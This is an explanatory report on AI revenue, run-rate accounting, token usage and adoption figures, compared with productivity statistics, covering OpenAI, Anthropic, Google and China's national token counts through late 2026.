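# AI revenue, usage and adoption as evidence of economic value, compared with productivity statistics

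## What the figures measure and why they seem to disagree

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) publish their sales and user numbers. Government statisticians publish how much an economy produces per hour worked. Economists, investors and forecasters use both sets of figures to judge AI's value and progress, but in 2026 the two give very different impressions.

Sales and user numbers have grown at a pace with few precedents. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a yearly rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Both companies are frontier labs, the few firms that train the most capable models. OpenAI alone reported over a billion active users in July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

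Productivity has not risen nearly as fast as AI revenue. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has so far had only a small effect on productivity across the economy. US productivity growth has picked up, but they think most of the causes predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold, to $17 billion, between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Over the same twelve months, output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

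Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because a small industry can grow fast without adding much to the economy. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, which they put at about a thousandth of the world economy. If that market tripled, the extra sales would equal about 0.2 percent of world output. AI companies can therefore multiply their revenue for several years while economic totals barely change. The harder dispute is over how much buyers gain, which may be much more or much less than they pay.

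### The basic terms

Run-rate revenue, also called annualized revenue, is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. The usual method multiplies the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026). Suppose a new company sells nothing until November, then takes in $1 million that month and $2 million in December. Its run rate at the end of December is $24 million, but its actual revenue for the year is $3 million. Anthropic uses a slightly different formula. It multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, multiplies monthly subscription fees by 12, and adds the two, according to its stock market listing filing, as reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). For a fast-growing company, any such formula gives a higher number than actual revenue for the past year.

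A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. A count of tokens roughly measures how much work the models are processing. It is also a rough guide to cost, because AI companies bill much of their customers' use by the token. However, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, another Federal Reserve staff publication, that a more capable model may cost more per token and need fewer tokens to finish the same task.

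An adoption rate is the share of people or firms that report using AI within a stated period. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* puts the rate for the second half of that year at roughly one person in six worldwide. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Neither rate measures the amount of use, so someone who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as a programmer who works with AI all day. Intensity of use, meaning the hours, tasks, tokens or spending per worker, must be measured separately. Soto and colleagues cite surveys in which use remains shallow even where many firms report adoption.

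Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. A bakery that makes 1,000 loaves in 100 hours of work produces 10 loaves an hour. If it makes 1,050 loaves in the same 100 hours the next year, its labour productivity has grown by 5 percent.

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that measured growth in labour and capital does not explain. Suppose the bakery produced its extra loaves after adding 10 percent to its stock of ovens and other equipment. The standard calculation weights the growth of each input by its share of costs. If labour makes up 60 percent of the bakery's costs and capital 40 percent (leaving flour aside), the new equipment accounts for 0.4 × 10 = 4 percentage points of the 5 percent growth in output. The remaining 1 point is TFP growth. The distinction matters for AI because a firm that buys servers or software is adding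 to its capital, and economists can easily credit too much of the resulting gain to the equipment or to the technology.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles both productivity measures for the United States, explains in its *Questions and Answers* that it produces no separate figure for AI's contribution, although any efficiency that AI brings should end up in the totals. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) notes that the national accounts, which supply the output data, have no line item for AI either. Economists therefore have to infer AI's share, for example by comparing industries that use AI heavily with industries that hardly use it.

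Two other terms describe how far a technology's effects reach. A general-purpose technology is one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. Carollo and colleagues say AI appears to have all three traits, and they expect large, lasting productivity effects even though they find small ones today. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by doing most human work. That is a much higher bar than being a general-purpose technology. The personal computer is a common example of a general-purpose technology, and people still do most of the work. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* treats transformative AI as a threshold whose date forecasters try to estimate.

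### From capability to output per hour

The AI market figures and the productivity figures measure different stages of one process. Soto and colleagues describe the sequence that economists associate with general-purpose technologies: the technology improves and gets cheaper, then firms adopt it and invest in it, and productivity rises across the economy only after that. Separating use from payment gives four stages: capability, use, payment and output per hour.

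Suppose a model becomes able to draft a routine contract, which is a gain in capability. Some lawyers try it, perhaps on free accounts, and use rises. Their firm then buys subscriptions for everyone, and the AI company records revenue. If the firm then completes more contracts in the same number of hours, its output per hour rises. Some months later, that rise enters the official statistics, combined with the effects of everything else happening in the economy.

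A model's ability to do a task does not always lead to use, revenue or benefit to the firm that buys it. Few firms may use a capable model, because they face the fixed cost of fitting it into their own systems as well as the running cost of each query. Soto and colleagues note that outsiders cannot observe the fixed cost directly. People may also use AI heavily and pay nothing for it. Sales figures exclude consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay. A firm may also pay for AI that does little for it, as an experiment or because its competitors are buying.

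Economists argue most about the last link, from payment to output per hour. Experiments with individual workers consistently find that AI tools make them faster. But most of these experiments time single tasks, such as writing a piece of code, and a 10 percent gain on one task doesn't necessarily give a firm 10 percent more output. If the law firm's partners still review every contract at the old speed, faster drafting only lengthens the queue for review. Output is also hard to measure. Statisticians often infer the output of service industries from revenue, so falling prices can distort the estimate. And when a firm uses AI to make something else, AI's contribution is spread through the output of other industries and is hard to isolate.

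Spending on data centres counts as investment and adds to GDP before anyone uses them, so AI can lift economic growth without yet making any worker more productive. Revenue also feeds back into AI development, in a loop that You and Bye describe: better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which produces better AI.

| Link | Main measures | How often they appear |
|---|---|---|
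| Capability | Benchmark scores; the length of task a model can complete | Irregularly, as new models come out |
| Use | Census Bureau survey of US firms | Every two weeks |
| | Share of people using AI, from Microsoft | By half-year |
| | User and token counts from AI companies | When a company chooses |
| Payment | Run-rate revenue | When a company chooses |
| | Revenue in company accounts | Quarterly, for companies that publish them |
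| Output per hour | US labour productivity | Quarterly, first estimate within 40 days |
| | US total factor productivity | Annually |

For the capability row, the evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete at a set success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. The first estimates in the bottom rows are provisional. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the agency revises its quarterly labour productivity figure about 30 days after first publishing it, and again about 60 days later. About four times in five, the second revision leaves the growth rate between 1.0 percentage point below and 1.3 points above the first estimate. An ordinary revision could therefore move a first estimate of 2 percent to 1 percent or 3.3 percent. An effect of 0.2 percent, the size of the extra AI sales in the earlier example,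 would be too small to distinguish from these revisions.

### Why forecasters care

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Forecasters disagree about whether to use economic figures in them and, if so, which ones.

Some people infer from weak productivity data that transformation is far off. They reason that an AI system able to do much of human work cheaply would sell in huge quantities and let firms produce far more per hour. Economists see no such jump that they can attribute to AI, so on this view today's systems must fall well short. The view relies on findings like Goldman Sachs's. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank's analysts found no link across the economy as a whole, but gains of about 30 percent in two particular uses.

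The sceptics' argument assumes that productivity responds quickly, and past technologies give little reason to expect that. In a research note on the personal computer that Fortune (2026) covered in July, Goldman's Elsie Peng estimated that productivity got worse for four years, stayed flat for four more, and showed a statistically significant gain only in year eight. The boom that people now associate with the computer came some 15 years after it went on sale. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so on that schedule the statistics of 2026 would look weak whether AI's eventual effect were large or small. But people had to reorganize their work around the computer, and an AI that could take over whole jobs might need less of that. The longer such a system were on sale without a visible effect, the stronger the sceptics' argument would be.

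Some also dispute that the productivity data are weak. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whose article Fortune (2026) quoted in February, treats the recent revival in US productivity as already a sign of AI's power. But International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve research attributes much of the revival to investment and to heavier use of equipment and labour.

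Others answer that revenue and usage are earlier and better signals. The economist Diane Coyle, in BasisPoint Insight's *Measuring AI’s Economic Impact*, calls GDP growth a lagging indicator at best, since steam power and electricity took decades to register in official statistics. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, also expect signs of an AI transformation to be hard to see in current statistics. Revenue appears earlier, and because buyers are spending money, it is stronger evidence than a count of free accounts. The essay *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that growth this fast is also rare, since almost no other companies have kept more than doubling their revenue each year once they were earning several billion dollars. You and Bye therefore treat every further quarter of such growth as evidence about where AI is heading, while allowing that it may soon slow as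 it has in other industries.

Both kinds of figure may also be poor guides to capability. Revenue can rise because more customers discover an unchanged product, which economists call diffusion. You and Bye themselves expect that sales would keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow. Capability can also rise without affecting sales. Carollo and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is speeding up research, but proofs are not sold and add almost nothing to measured output. Forecasters who take this view look at what models can do. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for example, predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. Soto and colleagues point out that capability tests can show that a model is able to do a task without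 showing whether using it for that task is worth the cost.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Much of the argument conflates three questions: whether AI is worth what its buyers pay, whether it raises output across the economy, and whether it is close to transformative.

Revenue is most useful for judging whether AI is worth its price to buyers, but it is imperfect evidence because buyers can be mistaken or may only be paying for a trial. A purchase can also benefit the buyer without adding to the economy's output. If a shop uses AI to write better advertisements and wins customers from a competitor, the subscription can pay for itself even if total sales don't change. Conversely, a free chatbot that saves a self-employed accountant an hour a day can raise output per hour without producing any subscription revenue.

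Productivity statistics are the natural test of whether AI raises output across the economy, though they are slow and noisy. But even clear evidence that it does would not show that AI is close to transformative. You and Bye describe a scenario in which the two labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year, capabilities then stop improving in August 2027, and AI still grows into a trillion-dollar industry as more customers adopt it. Such an industry could add noticeably to productivity while people still did most of the work.

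Sales and productivity figures describe AI systems already in use, but whether AI is close to transformative depends on what the next systems will be able to do. The figures can still inform a forecast. Several more years of tripling revenue would be hard to explain unless AI were taking over a growing share of valuable work, and productivity would be unlikely to stay flat through a decade of heavy spending if AI could do most jobs.

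## How AI revenue is counted and how fast it has grown

Most published revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are run rates, and most came from company announcements or leaks to journalists. Anthropic first published detailed accounts on October 26, 2026, when it filed an S-1, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. Readers can now check Anthropic's earlier reported figures against those accounts.

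### From a customer's payment to a headline

Dividing a run rate by 12 gives roughly the monthly sales it was based on. Anthropic's run rate reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, which implies about $5.4 billion in sales in one month.

Anthropic and OpenAI both ended 2025 with run rates far above their actual revenue for the year. Anthropic said its run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, in a statement that Willison quotes. Its revenue for the year was nearly $4.6 billion, about half as much, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. OpenAI entered 2026 with a run rate of $20 billion. Its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, about two-thirds as much, according to leaked audited accounts summarized in Virtual Uncle's *OpenAI “Lost” $38.5 Billion Last Year*. The gap is wider for Anthropic because it grew faster, so a larger share of its sales came in the last months of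 the year.

Even specialists confuse the run rate with the year's sales. *Do AI Markets Face a Circular Financing Problem?* (2026), from the large market research firm IDC, gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $20 billion, which matches the run rate and overstates the year's sales by half.

Anthropic's S-1 confirmed earlier leaks about its revenue. In August, Bloomberg reported from company documents that Anthropic had taken in $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion in the second (cited in Axios (2026), *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*). The S-1 put revenue at $16.3 billion for the half-year (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and $11.6 billion for the second quarter (Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Anthropic's announced run rate was also close to its actual revenue. The company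 said in May that its run rate had passed $47 billion, and its second-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $46 billion.

### Gross and net revenue

Cloud providers rent out computing power over the internet. The three largest, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also resell Claude, Anthropic's family of models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes from sales through their marketplaces. The provider keeps a cut of each sale, so an AI company can record either gross revenue, which is everything the customer paid, or net revenue, which is only the share the AI company keeps.

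When a customer pays $100 to use an Anthropic model through a cloud provider, the provider keeps about $16 on average, according to a Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

| | Gross treatment | Net treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| AI company records as revenue | $100 | $84 |
| AI company records the provider's cut as an expense | $16 | $0 |
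| AI company has left | $84 | $84 |

The AI company ends up with the same money either way, but its reported revenue differs by $16.

Anthropic reports partner sales gross, counting the full amount customers pay, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. Both comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on whether the AI company is the principal in the sale, meaning that it controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product, or only an agent. Accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

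The choice matters fairly little for Anthropic. If cloud providers keep 16 percent of about half its sales, net treatment would lower its revenue by about 8 percent. A person familiar with its finances gave Axios a range of 6 to 10 percent. An 8 percent cut would lower Anthropic's figure for its run rate at the end of October from $81 billion to about $75 billion.

### How OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

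In late September, Mills reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, and other outlets carried similar figures. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its September run rate was almost $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) traced the higher figure to an earlier briefing. That figure included partner sales in full because investors had wanted a number they could compare directly with Anthropic's, but the journalists who first reported it presented it as OpenAI's ordinary run rate.

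The 16 percent cut that Anthropic pays does not easily explain the size of the correction. If OpenAI's partners kept the same share, they would have to sell $125 billion of its services a year for their cuts to reach $20 billion, far more than OpenAI's entire revenue on either basis. Partners must keep a much larger share of some sales, or the higher figure included sales from which OpenAI normally records very little revenue. Microsoft's resale of OpenAI models to its own cloud customers could be one source of such sales. The Information reported that OpenAI's cut of those sales made up only 5 percent of its annualized revenue in 2024. Mills does not break down the $20 billion.

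The correction also casts doubt on the growth rate in the first report. Mills wrote in September that the run rate had grown more than 70 percent since the start of July. But OpenAI had said in August that its run rate was above $40 billion after growing more than 20 percent in July, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. That implies a run rate of about $33 billion at the start of July. Growth from $33 billion to $50 billion is about 50 percent, which is still very fast for one quarter.

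### Growth since 2023

OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022, according to You and Bye. It began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in February 2023 and reached a $1 billion run rate by the end of that August. The table gives approximate run rates since then. The combined figures up to August 2026 come from You and Bye, and the last one is the sum of its row. Rows do not always add up exactly because the underlying reports differ in date and rounding.

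| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $1.6–2 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $6 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $20 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion |

Combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. From January to August 2026, it grew at a pace equivalent to 7.5-fold a year. You and Bye prefer the combined series because part of Anthropic's growth came at OpenAI's expense.

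The research group Epoch AI, which publishes You and Bye's newsletter, has also fitted growth curves to each company's reported run rates. It found that OpenAI's revenue grew by a factor of 13.8 a year from March to December 2023, then by a steadier 3.2 a year until August 2025. In a later analysis that starts when each company reached $1 billion, Epoch AI estimated that revenue grew by a factor of 3.4 a year at OpenAI and 10 a year at Anthropic, with some evidence that Anthropic slowed to a factor of 7 after July 2025.

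Anthropic then grew far faster than either of those rates. Growth of 10 times a year would have taken it from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $34 billion by the end of July 2026, and the reported figure was nearly twice that. The companies' forecasts were also too low. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI budgeted for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic expected 4 times at most. By the end of October, OpenAI had grown about 2.5 times and Anthropic 9 times.

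Individual figures in these series are uncertain. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* (Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati) puts OpenAI's run rate at $1.6 billion in late 2023, while Epoch AI's fitted series has $2 billion at the end of that year. Epoch AI's estimate of revenues for 2023 and 2024 allowed for errors of about 30 percent in each reported figure and two weeks in its date. Errors of that size hardly affect the conclusion that combined revenue grew about fourteenfold in two years, but they can be as large as the growth in a single quarter.

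You and Bye judge that the two labs are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. IDC compares Anthropic with Salesforce, a large seller of business software. Anthropic's run rate grew from $87 million in January 2024 to $30 billion in April 2026, while Salesforce took 20 years to grow by a similar amount. The comparison probably favors Anthropic slightly, because IDC seems to have used full-year revenue for Salesforce, while Anthropic's $30 billion is about one month's sales scaled up to a year. Correcting for that would delay Anthropic's date by some months, which is small compared with 20 years.

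### The slowdown in the second half of 2026

Growth has since slowed sharply. Anthropic reported a run rate of about $81 billion as of October 31 in a filing with the US securities regulator, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is 1.25 times the $65 billion of three months earlier. At that pace, the run rate would multiply by about 2.4 in a year (1.25⁴), compared with about 30 at the pace of the first seven months of 2026.

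OpenAI's run rate rose from just over $40 billion in August to almost $50 billion in September. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune in early December. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

You and Bye estimate that the two labs' combined revenue was about $55 billion at the end of March. Based on that estimate, revenue grew at an annualized rate of about 11 times in the first quarter, 7 times from April to July, and 2.4 times from August to October. The latest pace is slower than that of 2024 or 2025, but at that pace revenue would still more than double in a year, from a base about twenty times larger than at the start of 2025.

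A growth rate calculated from three months is sensitive to small errors, and You and Bye warn against taking such short-run calculations literally. Anthropic's growth after July works out at 2.9 times a year if its July run rate was $62 billion instead of $65 billion, and 2.0 times if it was $68 billion.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45 percent on the second. About $5.4 billion of that came in July, which leaves an average of $5.7 billion a month for August and September, or an annual run rate of about $68 billion. Sales therefore hardly grew in those two months, and most of the rise in the run rate to $81 billion came in October. Ehsan likewise describes a one-month surge in the filing.

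Mowshowitz blames the weak summer mainly on products. Users disliked several of Anthropic's new models, another had unpopular rules on data retention, and OpenAI's competing Astra model was impressive. Some observers thought customers also use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and October's sales fit that expectation. But Anthropic's October surge coincided with OpenAI's standstill, so some customers may have switched from OpenAI to Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Reuters' sources expected Anthropic to reach $100 billion by the end of December. Getting there from $81 billion would take two months of growth at an annual rate of about 3.5 times.

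### Counting the whole industry once

The two labs are part of a supply chain. Nvidia and other companies sell chips to cloud providers, which rent computing power to the labs. The labs sell access to their models to users and to companies that build applications on them. Each company counts what its customers pay as revenue, so the same dollar can appear in several companies' accounts.

Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* uses Cursor, a coding tool that relies on other companies' models, to show how the same spending can be counted more than once. Of every $100 that a customer pays Cursor, about $60 goes to Anthropic or OpenAI for tokens, and about $30 of that goes on to a cloud provider. The three companies' recorded revenues add up to about $190, although the customer spent only $100.

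Adding up only what final customers spend avoids the double count. Subtracting what each company pays the next one from its revenue gives the same total of $100, made up of $40 for Cursor, $30 for the lab and $30 for the cloud provider. The research firm Exponential View did this for the whole generative AI industry by building income and cash-flow statements for every major company and assigning each layer its share.

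The firm's founder, Azeem Azhar, told the economist Paul Krugman in a June 2026 interview that deduplicated revenue was at a run rate of $150 billion at the end of May (Krugman (2026), in *Talking With Azeem Azhar*). He put revenue over the previous 12 months at about $90 billion, of which $60 billion came from the United States. Exponential View's report later that month put the run rate at $175 billion and the 12-month total at $110 billion. One more month of growth explains part of the increase, and the rest presumably comes from revisions or a change in what the firm counted.

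The published figures are at least consistent with each other. Exponential View found that revenue had grown about 35 percent a quarter for over a year, according to CFA UK's *The State of the AI Economy*. If revenue grew steadily at that pace to reach a run rate of $175 billion, it would total about $100 billion over the previous 12 months, close to the $110 billion reported. However, the CFA UK post mislabels the $110 billion as revenue for 2025 and the $175 billion as a projection for 2026, which would lead readers to underestimate how fast the industry was growing.

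Chip revenue reflects expectations about AI more than current demand for it, so a simple sum of AI revenue can be misleading. In the first quarter of 2026, final customers spent about $30 billion on generative AI while chipmakers took in about $100 billion, according to DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*. *AI sales start to justify data-center spending boom, report says* (Equipment Finance News, 2026) puts customer spending that quarter at $25 billion, excluding China. Cloud providers and labs were buying chips to serve customers they expected to have later, and they paid largely with earlier profits and investors' money.

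Published estimates of "the AI market" in 2025 differ by a factor of 40, mostly because they measure different things. Dubach, in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, compares four of them:

- The investment firm Menlo Ventures counted $37 billion of spending on generative AI by American businesses.
- A sum of AI sellers' disclosed run rates comes to between $100 billion and $135 billion worldwide.
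- IDC put the market for what it calls AI solutions at $307 billion.
- The research firm Gartner forecast $1.478 trillion of AI spending of all kinds.

Dubach considers each figure correct for what it covers. Spending by final customers, with double counting removed, is the most relevant of these measures to what AI is worth to the people who use it.

The labs' revenue leaves out a good deal of that spending. Microsoft's AI products were reportedly earning $13 billion a year as of January 2025, much of it from selling other companies' models. Google also uses its models to improve its search engine, and any extra advertising revenue from this isn't counted as AI revenue. Epoch AI thinks the value of this internal use may be much larger than what Google earns from selling its models directly.

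### What customers pay for

Businesses provide more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Tully reports from the S-1 that 11,900 customers now spend more than $100,000 a year with the company, up about twelvefold from 950 at the end of September 2025. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by about the same factor over the year to September 2026, so the growth came largely from more companies becoming big customers.

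Much of the business revenue comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, had passed a $2.5 billion run rate by February 2026, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Anthropic's total run rate was then between $9 billion and $30 billion, so Claude Code made up between 8 and 28 percent of it. Programming's share was higher, because sales to outside coding tools such as Cursor count as ordinary business access. The Morningstar analyst calls Claude Code the biggest cause of the company's growth. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became useful enough for many more buyers around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025, just before revenue rose sharply. Many people use Claude Code through an employer's account, so these categories overlap and their shares cannot be added.

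Less is known about OpenAI's sources of revenue. Its first big product was the ChatGPT subscription, and businesses have become more important since. In the September report that contained the $70 billion figure, Mills wrote that sales to businesses had more than doubled since the start of July, and that consumer revenue had grown by more in that quarter than in all of 2025. The figure for businesses needs particular caution because OpenAI had counted sales through cloud partners differently, and most of those sales are to businesses.

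Advertising is still a small business for OpenAI. Sacra estimates that it reached a run rate of $1 billion in August 2026, or about 2.5 percent of the company's total at the time. By comparison, The Daily Upside notes that Google sells more than $80 billion of advertising every quarter. Rijo reports that Anthropic sells no advertising and told investors it has no plans to.

### What a run rate leaves out

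A run rate treats the latest month's sales as if they would repeat all year. That is reasonable when customers buy on long contracts, but customers who pay by the token may not have committed to buying anything next month. A run rate doesn't show how much of Anthropic's usage customers had committed to by contract or whether they kept spending more over time, both of which the Morningstar analyst wanted to know.

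One-off projects inflate the figure too. Suppose a bank spends $1 million on tokens in October to have AI agents rewrite its old software. Anthropic multiplies four weeks of usage fees by 13, so the project adds $13 million to the run rate, although the bank may spend nothing in November. Across thousands of customers, such projects partly cancel out because some start as others finish, but not when many customers try a new model in the same month. Anthropic's October surge could include such spending. Ehsan reports that the company warned investors in the same filing that its growth may slow.

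Nolan reports that between 5 and 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. If the same share applied in October, these customers accounted for $4 billion to $6 billion of the run rate. Anthropic would lose that revenue if it detected the violations and closed the accounts.

Revenue can grow much more slowly than use when prices fall. Prices for leading American models fell by almost a quarter between mid-July and late August 2026, Benzinga reports, as cheaper Chinese models competed for customers. With prices down by a quarter, a company must sell a third more tokens to earn the same revenue. Exponential View estimates that each 10 percent cut in token prices raises use by 12 to 18 percent, according to CFA UK's summary. On that estimate, a 10 percent price cut raises revenue by only 1 to 6 percent.

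## What token counts measure

Some AI companies and governments publish token counts, which measure how much text and other data the models process, regardless of what anyone pays, if anything. These counts have grown several-fold in the past year. But a token counts the same whether it is part of a finished contract or part of a file that a program has already read many times.

### What counts as a token

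A language model splits text into tokens before it processes it. Each family of models splits text in its own way, so the same page may come to 500 tokens in one model and 600 in another. Many models also turn images, audio and video into tokens. AI companies usually distinguish several kinds when they send a bill:

- Input tokens are everything the model reads, including the user's question, any attached documents and the conversation so far.
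- Output tokens are what the model writes. They usually cost several times as much as input.
- Reasoning tokens are output in which the model works through a problem before it answers. The user often sees only a summary of them, or nothing, but normally pays the output price.
- Cached tokens are input that the model has processed recently. The company stores the intermediate results and charges a fraction of the normal price.

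AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, read far more tokens than chatbots do. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) describes how they repeatedly retrieve information, read context, call other software and process the results. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the agent normally sends it the record of the work so far at each step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to that record. After 100 steps the record is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens. A task with 200 steps takes 40.2 million, about four times as many. Agents can trim the record to limit this, and caching makes the re-reading cheaper. Failed attempts and retries also use tokens.

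An everyday question takes about 1,000 tokens and a coding agent that runs all day takes about 7 million, according to *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). A 90-second episode of an AI-generated drama takes 5 to 10 million.

### The published series

Google reports two very different token counts. The larger one covers all its products, including the AI summaries that Google places above search results, which users get without asking for them. Value The Markets' *Google's Token Processing* puts this count at 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024, 480 trillion in May 2025, 1.3 quadrillion (1,300 trillion) in October 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026.

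The smaller figure covers only Google's API, the connection through which customers' own programs use its models. *Google's 52x AI Growth* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that API traffic rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to over 10 billion in the fourth. Google's chief executive reported 16 billion and 22 billion for the next two quarters (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). By October the rate was nearly 32 billion, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Traffic was then about 4.6 times its level a year earlier. At the rates of spring 2026, the API handled between 700 trillion and 1 quadrillion tokens a month, about a quarter of Google's total. The rest came from Google's own products, many of them free to use.

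Other American companies publish less. OpenAI said at its developer conference in October 2025 that its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute, slightly fewer than Google's did at about that time. Tunguz reports that Microsoft said over 250 of its customers were on course to use more than a trillion tokens each in a year.

China's government publishes a national total of token use. TechNode (2025) reported that daily use rose from 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024 to over 30 trillion by the end of June 2025. Daily use reached 100 trillion by the end of 2025 and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026).

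观察者网 reports that the token use Chinese officials monitor was 175 trillion a day in June 2026, and that an estimate with a wider scope was 500 trillion. *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (金融界, 2026), which summarizes a report by a state research institute, puts the wider estimate at nearly four times its December 2025 level. That implies about 130 trillion a day in December, when the official count was 100 trillion. The wider estimate was therefore about 30 percent higher than the official count in December and almost three times as high in June. Either the uses that only the wider estimate covers grew very quickly, or its scope changed.

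Several claims about China mix these counts. 李 (2026), in *从1000亿到500万亿*, reports 5,000-fold growth by comparing the official figure for early 2024 with the wider estimate for June. The official count alone grew 1,750-fold. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) covers a forecast of 100 quadrillion tokens for the year, an average of 274 trillion a day. At the wider estimate of 500 trillion a day, China would use 92 quadrillion in the second half of the year alone, so the forecast is almost certainly based on a narrower count.

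Company figures are also hard to reconcile with the national total. CGTN (2026) reported in June that Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, used more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March. That would leave 20 trillion for all other AI services in China, so ByteDance may count some use that the government does not.

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection, publishes the traffic for each model. It processed 46.7 trillion tokens in the week to July 5, 2026, according to *23.45万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续十周领跑，包揽榜单前六* (宋, 2026). *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 252 trillion for the week to November 29. EconoTimes names no source, but its figure appears to continue the OpenRouter series, because the number of weeks Chinese models had led rose from 10 to 31 in the 21 weeks between the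 two figures.

Both articles misleadingly call the OpenRouter total "global". The July figure, 6.7 trillion tokens a day, is about 4 percent of China's official count for June. OpenRouter's users aren't typical either. Carollo and colleagues note that open models, which anyone can download and run, are gaining share quickly on OpenRouter, while fewer than 6 percent of American consumers who use AI use such models. They think others may later do what OpenRouter's heavy users do now.

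The table converts the main series to tokens per day.

| Series | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | 15 trillion (May 2025) | 103 trillion (May 2026) |
| Google, API only | 10 trillion (third quarter of 2025) | 46 trillion (October 2026) |
| China, official count | 30 trillion (June 2025) | 175 trillion (June 2026) |
| China, wider estimate | 130 trillion (December 2025) | 500 trillion (June 2026) |
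| OpenRouter | 1 trillion (late 2025) | 36 trillion (November 2026) |

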